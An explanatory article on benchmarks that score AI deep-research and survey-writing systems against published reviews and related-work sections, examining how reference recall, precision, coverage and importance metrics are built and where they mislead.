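# Benchmarks that use published reviews and related-work sections to test AI literature synthesis

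## How a published review becomes a test

Benchmarks for AI literature synthesis use fixed tasks and scoring methods to compare how well AI systems find, summarise and organise the existing research on a topic. Some of these benchmarks use reviews that experts have already published. The AI system writes a report on the same topic as a published review, and the benchmark measures how closely the report agrees with the review. It may compare the papers they cite, the facts they contain, or the headings they use to divide the field.

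These benchmarks use two kinds of published text, survey articles (also called reviews) and related-work sections. *SciReviewGen* (Kasanishi, Isonuma and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them by scope. A review organises and comprehensively summarises research across a whole field, while a related-work section is the part of an ordinary research paper that describes where that paper stands relative to previous studies. Reviews also tend to have many more references. The reviews in *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) average 153, and the related-work sections in *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) average 23.

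The systems under test are mostly deep research systems, which use language models to search repeatedly, read sources and write a long report with citations. OpenAI and Google both offer them. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system breaks a complex request into steps and uses what it has found to decide what to look for next. Li and colleagues note that these systems can finish in minutes work that once took a person days or weeks. That speed is much of their appeal, and it is also why someone has to check the results.

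### Why long cited reports are hard to grade

Unlike a quiz question, a survey of a research field has no single right answer that a program can check. Two competent specialists writing on the same topic will choose somewhat different papers and put them in a different order, and both surveys may be good. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their own benchmark's task lacks a simple notion of correctness, and that the expert's reference list is one reasonable list among possibly many. Li and colleagues add that researchers do not broadly agree on what makes a report good.

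Specialists could write model answers or mark the reports, but they are scarce and their time is expensive. For *OpenScholar* (2024), Asai, He and colleagues recruited doctoral students and scientists to write 108 answers to literature questions, which took 56 minutes each on average, or about 100 hours in total. Yifei, Chang and colleagues write in *ResearchQA* (2025) that this dependence on experts has concentrated evaluation in fields like AI, where researchers can easily enlist their colleagues. A cheaper substitute is an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares reports, but Han and colleagues warn that it may miss errors that only a domain expert would notice.

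Purpose-made answers also become outdated as new papers appear, and once they are public, the next generation of models may train on them. Patel and colleagues give both as reasons for drawing on a continuing supply of new papers instead.

Published reviews save benchmark builders much of the work, because experts have already written them and peer reviewers have usually checked them. The builders still have to select which reviews to use. For *SurGE* (Su, Xie and colleagues, 2026), annotators spent about ten minutes vetting each candidate survey.

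### The construction, step by step

The suites differ in detail, but most of them follow the same six steps.

1. Select the source reviews, that is, the published texts from which the tasks and answers will come. Li and colleagues searched the arXiv repository of research papers for titles containing "survey" or "review", kept those that had passed peer review, and ended up with 678, from which they drew 100. Su and colleagues required at least 20 citations and the approval of two annotators, which left 205.

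2. Turn each review into a task. The plainest prompt just names a topic. Li and colleagues worked backwards: they gave a language model the full text and date of a survey and had it write the request to which that survey would be the ideal answer. Patel and colleagues give the system the abstract of a research paper and ask for the related-work section that belongs with it.

3. Set a cutoff date, after which the system may use no publication. A survey from March 2023 cannot cite a paper from 2024, so without a cutoff the system and the expert would be working from different literatures. Benchmark makers normally take the date from the source review itself, and some write it into the prompt.

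4. Extract the answer key, the expert material against which a report will be scored. For a bibliography this is largely mechanical. Software reads the citation commands in the survey's source file and keeps the works that the main text cites. A list of facts or a checklist takes a language model to distil it from the prose. For *TaxoBench* (2026), Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues had annotators transcribe the diagram in which each survey sorts its field into categories.

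5. Run the system, either on the live web or on a fixed collection. Su and colleagues supply a collection of about 1.09 million paper records, so every system searches the same shelf and others can repeat the run. The price is that about 30% of the papers cited in their surveys were unavailable for the collection. The live web is closer to real use, but it changes from week to week, and it usually contains the source review.

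6. Score the report. To compare references, a program must decide when two entries are the same paper. Li and colleagues open every web address in the report, have a language model judge whether the page is a scholarly article and extract its title, and then look for that title in the survey's bibliography. Facts and headings rarely match word for word, so an LLM judge or a measure of similarity in meaning takes over there.

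Errors can occur at several of these points. If a page fails to load in the last step, or the model extracts a title wrongly, the system loses credit for a correct match.

### Reference recall and reference precision

When the answer key is the source review's bibliography, reference recall and reference precision measure how closely the references in the system's report match it. Recall is the share of the review's references that the report also cites, and precision is the share of the report's references that the review also cites.

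$$\text{reference recall} = \frac{|E \cap R|}{|E|} \qquad\qquad \text{reference precision} = \frac{|E \cap R|}{|R|}$$

For example, if a review has 50 references, a system's report has 20, and 8 papers appear in both, recall is 8/50, or 16%. Precision is 8/20, or 40%.

Raising either recall or precision tends to lower the other. Suppose the same system adds 80 references, 4 of which are in the review. It now has 12 matches among 100 references, so recall rises to 24% while precision falls to 12%. Some suites therefore also report F1, the harmonic mean of the two (twice their product, divided by their sum), which is low if either number is low. In this example, F1 is about 23% before the extra references are added and 16% after. *SurveyGen* (2025), a project on generating surveys with language models, uses all three measures.

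The score also depends on how results are averaged across reviews. Suppose the system then matches 12 of the 150 references in a second review, a recall of 8%. The mean of 16% and 8% is 12%, but pooling the references gives 20 matches out of 200, or 10%, because the longer review counts for more. Zhang and colleagues pool the matches for recall but average precision report by report. A gap of a few points between two papers' scores may come from such a choice.

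Neither number depends on what the report says about a paper. A report can cite all the right works and misdescribe each of them without lowering either score. Most suites separately measure citation support, which is whether a cited source backs the sentence that cites it. Confusingly, several papers use "citation recall" and "citation precision" to mean support rather than overlap with an expert's list. Asai and colleagues, for example, use citation recall to measure whether the statements that need a citation have one that supports them.

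### Where the answer key comes from

An answer key can be the bibliography of a published review. It can also come from the review's text or outline, as a set of single essential facts (which researchers call nuggets), a rubric (a checklist of items that an answer to one particular question should cover), or the review's headings and categories. One source can yield several keys. Patel and colleagues, for example, take both references and nuggets from the same related-work section. Experts can also write a key for the test without using a published review.

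ScholarQABench, the benchmark that Asai and colleagues built to evaluate their system OpenScholar, also has a purpose-written key. Specialists wrote its literature questions for the test, and people also wrote the rubrics and model answers for it, where these exist. A system therefore cannot lose points for disagreeing with a survey author's choice of references. Writers still often group it with the review-derived suites. Yifei and colleagues include it in a table comparing benchmarks with their own, and *SurveyGraph* (Yuan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenScholar alongside ReportBench. Most of ScholarQABench's 2,967 newly written questions have no answers. Only 100 come with a rubric and 108 with a full answer, while the other 2,759, in biomedicine and neuroscience, are questions only because annotation cost too much. The journal *Nature* has since accepted the paper, according to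 *Now in Nature* (2026), a notice from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), one of the institutions behind it. DEER is also purpose-written, and domain experts drafted both the prompts and the judge's guidance for its 50 tasks.

In ResearchQA, about 61% of the checklist items come from survey text, and a language model produced the rest from the question alone.

| Suite | Authors | Date | Source material | Tasks | What is scored |
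|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQABench | Asai and colleagues | Nov 2024 | Questions, rubrics and answers that experts wrote for the test; three older question sets | 2,967 new questions | Rubric items, citation support, content quality |
| ReportBench | Li and colleagues | 2025 | Survey articles | 100 | Overlap with the bibliography, truth of statements |
| DeepScholar-bench | Patel and colleagues | 2025 | Related-work sections | 63 (June set), 200 (November set) | Nuggets, important references, relevance, organisation, citation support |
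| ResearchQA | Yifei and colleagues | 2025 | Sections of survey articles | 21,400 questions, about 3,700 of them for testing | Rubric items |
| TaxoBench | Zhang and colleagues | Jan 2026 | Survey articles with a taxonomy diagram | 72 | Overlap with the bibliography, grouping of papers |
| SurGE | Su and colleagues | July 2026 | Survey articles | 205 | Reference recall, fit of citations, headings, prose |

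Computer science dominates this list. SurGE draws only on computer science, and every survey in TaxoBench concerns large language models. ResearchQA is the main exception, with 75 fields. In *SurveyLens*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that computer science also dominates the evaluation of survey-writing systems generally, and they offer a benchmark across ten disciplines. *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026) focuses on the academic value of generated surveys.

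### Earlier datasets and self-made evaluations

Published reviews served as model answers before deep research systems existed, but the early tests left out the search. In *Multi-XScience*, Lu, Dong and Charlin (2020) had models write one paragraph of a paper's related-work section, given the paper's abstract and the abstracts of the works to cite, about four on average. They scored the output with ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that a text shares with the original. Their results gave reason to distrust this score. A program that copied sentences from the abstracts, choosing them with the real paragraph in view, scored highest on both shared words and shared word pairs, but two human judges ranked its output last of three on a sample of 25. Kasanishi and colleagues extended the task to full reviews, using over 10,000 from computer science and some 690,000 cited papers. Their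 models still received the cited papers' abstracts and the chapter titles, and wrote one chapter at a time. The task deliberately excluded choosing the papers and grouping them into chapters, two of the skills that newer benchmarks focus on most.

Systems that did their own searching soon followed, and their developers made their own tests. *AutoSurvey* (2024) introduced a pipeline that writes an entire survey, and used several LLM judges to evaluate the results. At its longest setting, the system reached a citation recall of 82.25%, against 86.33% for human-written surveys. Citation recall here measures the quality of citations within the text, so it is not comparable with reference recall. *SurveyForge* (2025) also introduced both a survey-writing system and a benchmark. The benchmark compares each generated survey's references and content with those of one high-quality human survey on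 the same topic, and uses language models to grade the outline.

Su and colleagues object that both evaluations mainly validate the pipelines they came with and favour those pipelines' assumptions, which prevents a fair comparison with other systems. The worry is reasonable, and it applies to more than the two systems they name. Asai and colleagues introduced ScholarQABench in the same paper as OpenScholar, which did well on it, and Patel and colleagues published their own system, DeepScholar-ref, alongside DeepScholar-bench. Shared authorship is a reason to give more weight to results on suites whose makers had no competing system of their own, such as SurGE, though it does not prove that a test is biased.

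## Matching a survey's whole bibliography

The most direct way to use a published survey as an answer key is to count how many of the papers it cites also appear in the AI system's report. ReportBench and SurGE both do this, ReportBench on the live web and SurGE on a fixed collection of papers. The published scores look very low, with no survey-writing system in either suite reaching a reference recall of 9%. At least in ReportBench, this is partly because the systems cited far fewer works than the experts did.

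### How ReportBench builds its tasks

Li and colleagues started from a snapshot of arXiv's records and kept papers submitted since the start of 2020. They searched the titles for surveys and searched authors' comments on their submissions for "published" or "accepted", which they took as a sign of peer review. The title search also caught papers that weren't literature surveys, since a "survey" in astronomy is usually a systematic observation of the sky. They therefore used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to classify each paper as a literature survey or not, based on its title and abstract.

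The answer key comes from the LaTeX source that the authors used to typeset their paper. Authors often keep works in their bibliography file that they never cite, and the answer key excludes these.

The remaining 678 surveys were unevenly spread across subjects. Li and colleagues sorted them into ten areas of application, such as healthcare, transport and finance, and selected 100 that were spread more evenly. Four research experts checked the sorting. As the paper acknowledges, the selection still leans heavily towards science and engineering because arXiv does.

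For each survey, a language model wrote requests at three levels of detail, and each of the 100 tasks uses one of the three, picked at random. The shortest is a single sentence, such as a request for advances in representing radar data for self-driving cars, using only papers published before April 2025. The middle level is a paragraph that also names the main subtopics. The most detailed requests can be full specifications. One, on classifying text with graph neural networks, lists the models to analyse, the datasets to summarise and the conferences to favour. Every request also forbids the system to cite the source survey.

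These three levels probably differ in difficulty. A system given a model's name only has to look up the paper that introduced it, while a system given a one-sentence request has to discover that the model exists. The published scores pool all three levels, so readers cannot tell how many matches came from names in the request.

### The scores of July 2025

Li and colleagues collected the reports between 14 and 25 July 2025. They ran two commercial products by hand through their websites: OpenAI's Deep Research, which then used the o3 model, and Google's Gemini Deep Research, with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also tested four language models outside any research product, giving each one a Google search tool, a page reader and at most five tool calls per task. All six systems are now more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of how their successors would perform.

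The last column is the average number of references in a report divided by 153, the average number in a source survey. This column is not in the paper.

| System (July 2025) | Reference precision | Reference recall | References per report | Highest possible recall on a survey with 153 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 38.5% | 3.3% | 9.89 | 6.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 14.5% | 3.6% | 32.42 | 21.2% |
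| o3 with search | 29.9% | 3.1% | 12.26 | 8.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with search | 33.7% | 2.1% | 6.74 | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 23.7% | 1.2% | 5.47 | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 26.9% | 1.0% | 4.27 | 2.8% |

The two commercial products had almost the same recall but very different precision. Multiplying precision by the number of references gives roughly 3.8 matching papers in an OpenAI report and 4.7 in a Gemini report, so Gemini's 22 or 23 additional references added only about one match. Li and colleagues conclude that Gemini over-cites without covering much more of the important literature. They may be right, but the scores alone do not establish this, because the additional references could include good papers that the survey's authors left out.

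The four plain models cited few references partly because the experiment let them search or open a page only five times, which limited how many papers they could read. Even so, o3 under this restriction had nearly the same recall as the OpenAI product built on it. The product's main advantage was in ReportBench's separate checks of whether individual statements were true and supported.

### The ceiling that report length puts on recall

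If a report cites fewer works than the source survey, its recall cannot reach 100%, even if every reference matches. The maximum is the number of references in the report divided by the number in the survey. For a report with 10 references and a survey with 153, that is 10/153, or about 6.5%. OpenAI's 3.3% therefore looks much less like a failure to find the literature when compared with this maximum than with 100%.

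For any single report, the relation between the two measures is exact:

$$\text{reference recall} = \text{reference precision} \times \frac{|R|}{|E|}$$

Here $|R|$ is the number of references in the report and $|E|$ the number in the survey. Given precision and these two counts, recall adds no information about how well the system selected its papers. A system could double its recall by listing twice as many references at the same precision.

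With the averages for OpenAI's product, the formula gives 38.5% × 9.89/153, or 2.5%. This is a little below the published 3.3%, probably because the published figure is an average over surveys of different lengths. Ten references can cover up to 25% of a bibliography of 40, but a much smaller share of one of 300. For the same reason, 6.5% is the ceiling only for a survey of average length, and the benchmark's mean score could exceed it.

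The number of references a system cites is partly a product design choice. The sample requests ask for a survey in English "with citations where appropriate", and none specifies a number of references. Users of a deep research product may well prefer ten well-chosen sources to 150, but a system that gives them ten will have low recall.

Li and colleagues give a different reason for treating recall as a secondary signal: many of the 153 references support the same or overlapping statements. Suppose a survey cites six papers to show that researchers widely use a technique. A report that cites one of the six supports the point about as well but misses the other five. Recall counts each of those omissions the same as omitting the paper that introduced the technique.

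*Lacuna* (2026), which presents a research map for machine learning, treats recall similarly. Part of its evaluation uses 25 machine-learning surveys from ReportBench and compares titles directly instead of following links. These surveys cite roughly 140 papers on average, while the deep research systems tested cited about 6 to 16, so recall could not exceed about 4% to 11%. *Lacuna* recommends paying more attention to precision, F1 and the total number of matches.

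Of these, F1 only partly removes the problem. Written in terms of the two lists, it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|E \cap R|}{|E| + |R|}$$

and a long survey makes the denominator large whatever the system does. Ten perfect references against 153 give an F1 of only about 12%. The averages from July 2025 give about 6.1% for OpenAI's product and 5.8% for Gemini's, which hides the very large difference in how selective they were. The total number of matches is easier to interpret, though it carries no penalty for padding the list.

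### What an unmatched reference means

Precision avoids the length ceiling as long as the report is shorter than the survey. Li and colleagues describe it as the share of cited references that are relevant, which is too strong. A match is good evidence of relevance, since a paper picked at random from arXiv would almost never appear in a given survey's bibliography. A failure to match is much weaker evidence of irrelevance. The reference may be off topic or invented, but it may also be a sound paper that the survey's authors did not know, or left out because they had already cited similar ones. A precision of 38.5% therefore means that experts endorsed at least that share of the references, and some of the other 61.5% may also be good.

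A small comparison in physics suggests that harmless mismatches between bibliographies could be common. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) compared the literature ChatGPT listed for one research project with a human expert's selection. A July 2026 version, which the paper calls ChatGPT Pro 5.5, listed 44 papers, 4 of which the expert had also selected. The much older GPT-4o version listed 37, also with 4 matches. The two versions' lists had only 7 papers in common, but the titles of the remaining papers were similar. This is one project, and similar titles do not prove that the papers are equally useful, but the result fits the idea that different lists can cover much the same ground.

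Precision also depends on how selectively a system cites papers. A report that cited only the three most famous papers in a field would probably have near 100% precision but be useless as a survey. In ReportBench, Claude 4 Sonnet had more than twice the precision of Gemini Deep Research with about a fifth as many references. Comparing two systems on precision is fairer when they cite similar numbers of papers.

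### How SurGE fixes the collection

Su and colleagues also took their source surveys, dated 2020 to 2024, from arXiv, but all 205 are in computer science. Four doctoral students, supervised by a faculty member, vetted the candidates. Two students judged each one on its scholarly influence, coverage, organisation and citation quality, and marked it usable or not.

The two annotators judged whether a survey was good enough to use, and their judgements had a Cohen's kappa of 0.792 over 250 cases. This is high, since a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators did not build reference lists of their own, so the kappa doesn't measure whether two experts would choose the same papers for a topic.

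The collection holds 1,086,992 paper records with titles, abstracts and other details, but no full texts. Su and colleagues began with the papers cited by their surveys that were available on arXiv. They then added papers on related topics, found through arXiv's search, and a random sample of other computer science papers so that the collection would also cover subjects outside the benchmark. Their surveys cite 65.8 papers on average, less than half as many as the surveys in ReportBench.

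SurGE scores the bibliography only on recall, using the same formula as ReportBench, and treats this score as its measure of comprehensiveness. A separate score assesses whether each citation fits its place. Su and colleagues argue that a survey's reference list, though not necessarily complete, is the best available proxy for what experts consider a topic's core literature, because the surveys they use are highly cited and peer-reviewed.

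This is a reasonable defence of using published surveys, but it supports recall less well than it seems to. Researchers may cite a survey because its explanations or its classification of the field are useful, and few will have checked all of its references. Recall also doesn't separate core references from minor ones. It gives a paper that founded the field the same weight as the fifth example in a parenthesis, which is why Li and colleagues demoted it.

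### Where the references go missing in SurGE

Because the collection is fixed, Su and colleagues could test the search separately from the writing. They trained a retriever (a program that ranks papers by how well they fit a topic) on four-fifths of the surveys and compared it with BM25, a standard keyword method. Each figure below is the share of a survey's references that appeared among the top-ranked papers.

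| Papers retrieved | BM25 | Trained retriever |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.5% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 11.9% | 36.7% |
| 500 | 22.1% | 60.1% |
| 1,000 | 27.2% | 68.1% |

They then gave the trained retriever's top 100 papers to six survey-writing systems. Three used a simple pipeline, in which a language model summarises the papers in batches and then merges the summaries. The other three, AutoSurvey, SurveyForge and StepSurvey, were designed for writing surveys and all ran on the same small open model, Qwen2.5-14B. StepSurvey plans a survey's headings before it drafts the sections. Although the paper appeared in July 2026, none of the models is newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. The last column is recall multiplied by the average of 65.8 references.

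| System | Language model | Reference recall | Matched papers per survey (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pipeline | Qwen2.5-14B | 2.1% | 1.4 |
| Simple pipeline | GPT-4o | 4.2% | 2.8 |
| Simple pipeline | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.8% | 5.2 |
| AutoSurvey | Qwen2.5-14B | 3.5% | 2.3 |
| StepSurvey | Qwen2.5-14B | 6.3% | 4.1 |
| SurveyForge | Qwen2.5-14B | 8.7% | 5.7 |

Su and colleagues compare the retriever's 68% recall with the systems' results of under 10%, and conclude that the bottleneck is in selecting and synthesising information. This comparison overstates the gap, because the retriever needs to return 1,000 papers to reach 68%, and the systems received only 100. The most they could have reached with those 100 papers is 36.7%. About 24 of the papers each system received were in the source survey's bibliography. SurveyForge cited about 6 of those 24, and the weakest pipeline cited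 one or two.

A weaker version of the conclusion still holds, since even the best system left out three-quarters of the matching papers it had received. The reason is hard to establish because recall is the same whether a system cited few papers overall or cited many of the other 76, and Su and colleagues do not report how many references each system used.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) offers indirect evidence on whether short text explains low recall. It reuses 41 SurGE topics to test whether language models can rank surveys as experts do. The surveys from a simple pipeline averaged 2,156 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which left little room for references. The human surveys averaged 23,419 tokens, and AutoSurvey's were twice as long, at 47,028. If AutoSurvey's surveys were of similar length in SurGE's own experiment, short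 text cannot explain its 3.5% recall there.

The retriever's own results cast doubt on recall as a measure of survey quality. A list of its top 20 papers, with no text, would have had a recall of about 17%, roughly double that of the best system.

### What each design can isolate

AutoSurvey, StepSurvey and SurveyForge used the same model and the same 100 papers in SurGE, so the difference between 3.5% and 8.7% must come from how they plan and write. ReportBench doesn't allow that inference, because when a report lacks a reference, the system may never have found the paper, may have been unable to open it, or may have left it out as unnecessary in a short report.

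SurGE achieves this control by leaving out much of what a deep research system does. Su and colleagues replaced the search components of AutoSurvey and SurveyForge with their own retriever, so the final scores do not measure how well those systems search. The retriever also had an unusual advantage because it was trained on the bibliographies of 164 similar surveys, which show what papers such surveys tend to cite. BM25, which had no such training, found 12% of the references in its top 100 results. The collection lacks about 30% of the papers that the surveys cite, so recall could not exceed roughly 70% if the formula still counts the missing papers. ReportBench, by contrast, tests search as part of the complete product.

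The percentages from the two suites are not comparable. SurveyForge's 8.7% is more than twice Gemini Deep Research's 3.6%, but 8.7% of 65.8 references is about six papers, and Gemini's reports matched around five. Nearly all of the apparent difference comes from the length of the source surveys. Han and colleagues regard ReportBench as mainly a test of literature selection and of whether sources support the text, and they doubt that it measures a report's overall quality.

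### Later uses and newer systems

Later papers have tended to borrow parts of these suites instead of rerunning them in full, and their terms can mislead. *SurveyG* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2025) tested a new survey-writing system on ten SurGE topics and reported a "citation recall" of 91.4%, but this measures citation support and is not comparable with SurGE's recall. Yuan and colleagues report a "reference coverage" of 52.1% for SurveyGraph on four topics from another benchmark, with a budget of eight papers. That figure is not comparable with SurGE's recall either, because the benchmark is different and the budget is so small.

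Nguyen and colleagues set their system to include 300 papers in each survey. A list that long could in principle contain all of the roughly 66 references in an average SurGE survey, so its length would no longer limit recall. It would instead cap precision at about 22% (66/300).

Whole-bibliography matching is still in use. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (September 2026) applies precision, recall and F1 to the papers its search component retrieves. This tests the search directly, before a writing system has left any papers out.

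Recall can also be much higher, and easier to interpret, when the expert's list is short and the topic narrow. In August 2026, *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* compared deep research agents with an expert-curated set of references for calcium-binding data. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 53.7% of the set on average, with about 21 citations per run. Its best run recovered 74%, which implies that the set contained no more than about 30 papers, so the number of citations hardly limited the score. Recall varied widely between runs of the same system, from 37% to 74% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 5% to 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a task like this, a missed paper can mean missing measurements, whereas many of the references that a report misses in ReportBench only support claims that another citation already supports.

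## Matching only the references that matter

ReportBench and SurGE give every reference equal weight, but DeepScholar-bench separates the references that a good text must include from those that its writers could have dropped or replaced. It counts only the essential ones when checking what a report has missed. This distinction is sensible, but the benchmark's own validation gives only modest support to the way it classifies references.

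### The task and its two sets of papers

Patel and colleagues ask systems to write a paper's related-work section from its abstract. A system has to identify the lines of earlier research the paper belongs to, find the relevant publications and describe them briefly. The human-written sections average 497 words and 23 references, so an AI system can match their length far more easily than that of a full survey.

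The June 2025 set has 63 papers that appeared on arXiv between April and June of that year. They span 18 of arXiv's subject areas, nearly all in computer science. Patel and colleagues took only papers whose authors reported that a conference had accepted them, and excluded any with a related-work section of more than 1,000 words. The official download page, *DeepScholarBench Dataset*, also lists a filter that is not in the paper, which required authors to have an h-index of at least 25 (25 publications with at least 25 citations each). If Patel and colleagues applied this filter, the answer key reflects the citing habits of well-established researchers.

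The November 2025 set is larger and more varied. It has 200 queries from more than 75 subject areas, including physics, quantitative biology, economics and quantitative finance.

In the main tests, every system could search only arXiv, and the retrieval scores count only the arXiv links in a report. This makes matching more reliable than in ReportBench, but it leaves out part of the literature. About 63% of the references in the human sections are on arXiv. *TaxAgent*, a paper in the June set that uses language models to design fiscal policy, cites a 2015 economics working paper on reducing inequality. The working paper has no arXiv link, so finding it would not raise a system's retrieval score.

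### Three measures of retrieval

Patel and colleagues score a report's references in three ways, each of which addresses a different weakness of matching a whole bibliography.

The *relevance rate* addresses the problem that a good paper may be missing from the expert's list. An LLM judge, GPT-4o, grades each cited paper from 0 to 2 for relevance, and the score is the average grade divided by 2:

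$$RR(S) = \frac{1}{2|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \text{Rel}(s)$$

Here $S$ is the set of papers that the report cites. Four papers with grades of 2, 2, 1 and 0 give a score of 5/8, or 0.625. A paper can get the top grade even if the human authors never cited it. However, the judge's prompt includes the human related-work section, so the judge is not independent of the expert text. The published prompt also specifies a grade of 0 or 1, while the formula uses three grades.

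*Reference coverage* addresses the equal weighting of references. The judge labels each reference in the human section as important or not, and the score is the share of the important ones that the report also cites:

$$RC(S, E) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{s \in S} I[s \in E]$$

$E$ is the set of important, or "core", references, and $I$ is 1 if a cited paper is in $E$ and 0 otherwise. The metric is ordinary recall, computed over only the core references instead of the full reference list. The judge's instructions define a core reference as a notable earlier work with key information that a good related-work section must include. A relevant paper on an important topic does not qualify if another paper could replace it.

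*Document importance* is meant to detect reports whose sources are on topic but obscure. It compares the median number of citations that the report's sources have received with the median for the human section's sources, $S^*$:

$$DI(S, S^*) = \min\left(\frac{\text{median citations in } S}{\text{median citations in } S^*},\ 1\right)$$

The cap at 1 means a system gains nothing by citing papers more highly cited than those the authors chose. Citation counts are only a rough guide to importance, since they differ between fields and new papers have had little time to be cited.

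### Scores on the June 2025 set

Patel and colleagues tested three kinds of system, all built on models from mid-2025 or earlier. OpenAI's o3-deep-research is a commercial deep research system, which they ran through its API and connected to arXiv instead of its usual web search. The search agents are language models that can use an arXiv search tool for up to five rounds. DeepScholar-ref is the team's own pipeline, which runs two rounds of searches, filters and ranks the results, and writes from the best 30. They also ran older open-source systems, and the table includes one of these, OpenScholar.

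The last column multiplies coverage by 11.47, the average number of core references on arXiv per paper, to give a rough count.

| System (mid-2025) | Relevance rate | Reference coverage | Document importance | References per report | Core references found (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human sections | 0.585 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 23 | 11.5 |
| OpenAI o3-deep-research | 0.629 | 0.187 | 0.124 | 17 | 2.1 |
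| Search agent, o3 | 0.610 | 0.165 | 0.026 | 11 | 1.9 |
| Search agent, Claude Opus 4 | 0.583 | 0.131 | 0.008 | 13 | 1.5 |
| Search agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.583 | 0.061 | 0.010 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Search agent, GPT-4.1 | 0.490 | 0.050 | 0.009 | 10 | 0.6 |
| DeepScholar-ref, GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.659 | 0.162 | 0.008 | 17 | 1.9 |
| DeepScholar-ref, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.602 | 0.181 | 0.006 | 24 | 2.1 |
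| OpenScholar, Llama 4 Scout | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 9 | 0.1 |

Short reports explain much less of the poor coverage here than in ReportBench. OpenAI's system cited 17 papers on average, enough to include all 11 or 12 core references, but only about two of the papers it cited were core references. Even the Gemini search agent, with only six references, could have reached about 52%, but it scored 6.1%.

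OpenScholar's scores are probably misleading. The scoring counts only sources with arXiv links, but OpenScholar draws first on its own index of 45 million open-access papers, so its sources may not have come with those links. If the scores were accurate, its relevance rate of 0.017 would mean that a system made for scientific literature cited almost nothing on topic.

### Relevant papers, but few core references

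OpenAI's system scored higher on relevance than the human authors, at 0.629 against 0.585, yet it cited fewer than one in five of their core references. Both are possible because the relevance rate depends only on the papers that a report cites. A report that cites 17 recent papers on exactly the topic of the abstract could get full marks for all of them, and so a relevance rate of 1, even if none is among the authors' core references and its coverage is 0.

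The human references averaged only 1.17 out of 2, even though the judge was given the section that cites them all. The score is low mainly because the judge reads only the title and abstract of each cited paper, rather than because the papers were poorly chosen. Authors often cite a dataset, general method or tool for one particular purpose, and its abstract may have nothing in common with the new paper's subject. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar test in which an LLM judge gave ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled images, 20 out of 100 as a reference for a paper on recognising the stages of surgery.

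Search tools tend to have the opposite bias. Keyword search favours papers whose wording resembles the query, and a judge reading titles and abstracts will find these papers relevant. An older work that introduced a method under another name is harder to find from the abstract alone, though the authors know that their own work builds on it. This would produce the pattern in the table, although Patel and colleagues did not test the explanation directly. When they gave DeepScholar-ref the core references, its relevance rate rose to about 0.68, which fits this explanation. The lower human score therefore seems to come mainly from the references that the judge considered dispensable.

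The difference between 0.629 and 0.585 is also too small to show that the system chose better sources than the authors, because there are only 63 papers and the judge's relevance grades matched human annotators' grades 70% of the time.

### An unclear baseline for document importance

The document importance scores look worst, with every system but OpenAI's below 0.03. They are also the hardest to interpret, because Patel and colleagues give conflicting figures for the human-written sections. In one appendix table, the median number of citations per arXiv reference is 647.5, but in the discussion of the same data, 647.6 is the mean and the median is 36. Such a gap between mean and median is plausible, since a few papers with over 10,000 citations raise the mean.

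The meaning of OpenAI's score of 0.124 depends heavily on which number served as the baseline. If it was 647.5, the score corresponds to sources with a median of about 80 citations. The system's typical source would then be more highly cited than the authors' own, and the low score would result from dividing a median by a mean. If the baseline was 36, the score corresponds to a median of four or five citations. These conversions are rough, because the published scores are averages over reports and the human medians vary widely from section to section. Until the makers clear up the discrepancy, the scores are poor evidence that AI systems choose obscure papers.

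### Results on the November 2025 set

Patel and colleagues ran only four configurations on the November set, all with the same models as before.

| System | Relevance rate | Reference coverage | Document importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScholar-ref, Llama 4 Scout | 0.395 | 0.072 | 0.061 |
| DeepScholar-ref, GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.568 | 0.087 | 0.054 |
| Search agent, Llama 4 Scout | 0.179 | 0.034 | 0.124 |
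| Search agent, o3 | 0.623 | 0.078 | 0.763 |

Reference coverage fell for all four configurations. The o3 search agent went from 0.165 in June to 0.078 on the newer set, and DeepScholar-ref with GPT-4.1 and o3 went from 0.162 to 0.087. The newer set differs in its dates and its subjects, so either could be the cause. Relevance held up much better for the two o3 configurations, which is more evidence that citing papers on the right topic is a different skill from finding the ones the authors relied on.

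Patel and colleagues describe document importance on this set as broadly low, but the o3 search agent scored 0.763, up from 0.026 in June. Because no report can score above 1, an average of 0.763 means that more than half of its reports scored above 0.5. DeepScholar-ref, which also used o3, scored 0.054 on the same queries. A nearly thirtyfold jump in one system looks more like an unstable measure or an error than a real difference in search behaviour, though such a difference might account for some of it.

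### What has appeared since

DeepScholar-bench is meant to be a live benchmark, with an automated pipeline that can build new sets from new papers. Its makers promised monthly releases, but in February 2026 the official download page still offered only the 63 papers of the June set, without the November queries. Researchers continue to use the older papers. In July 2026, *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) froze them and the works they cite into a fixed collection of 1,062 documents, which gives up the main advantage of a live benchmark. It used the collection, with an average of 17.7 target references per task, to test a small model running on a single computer.

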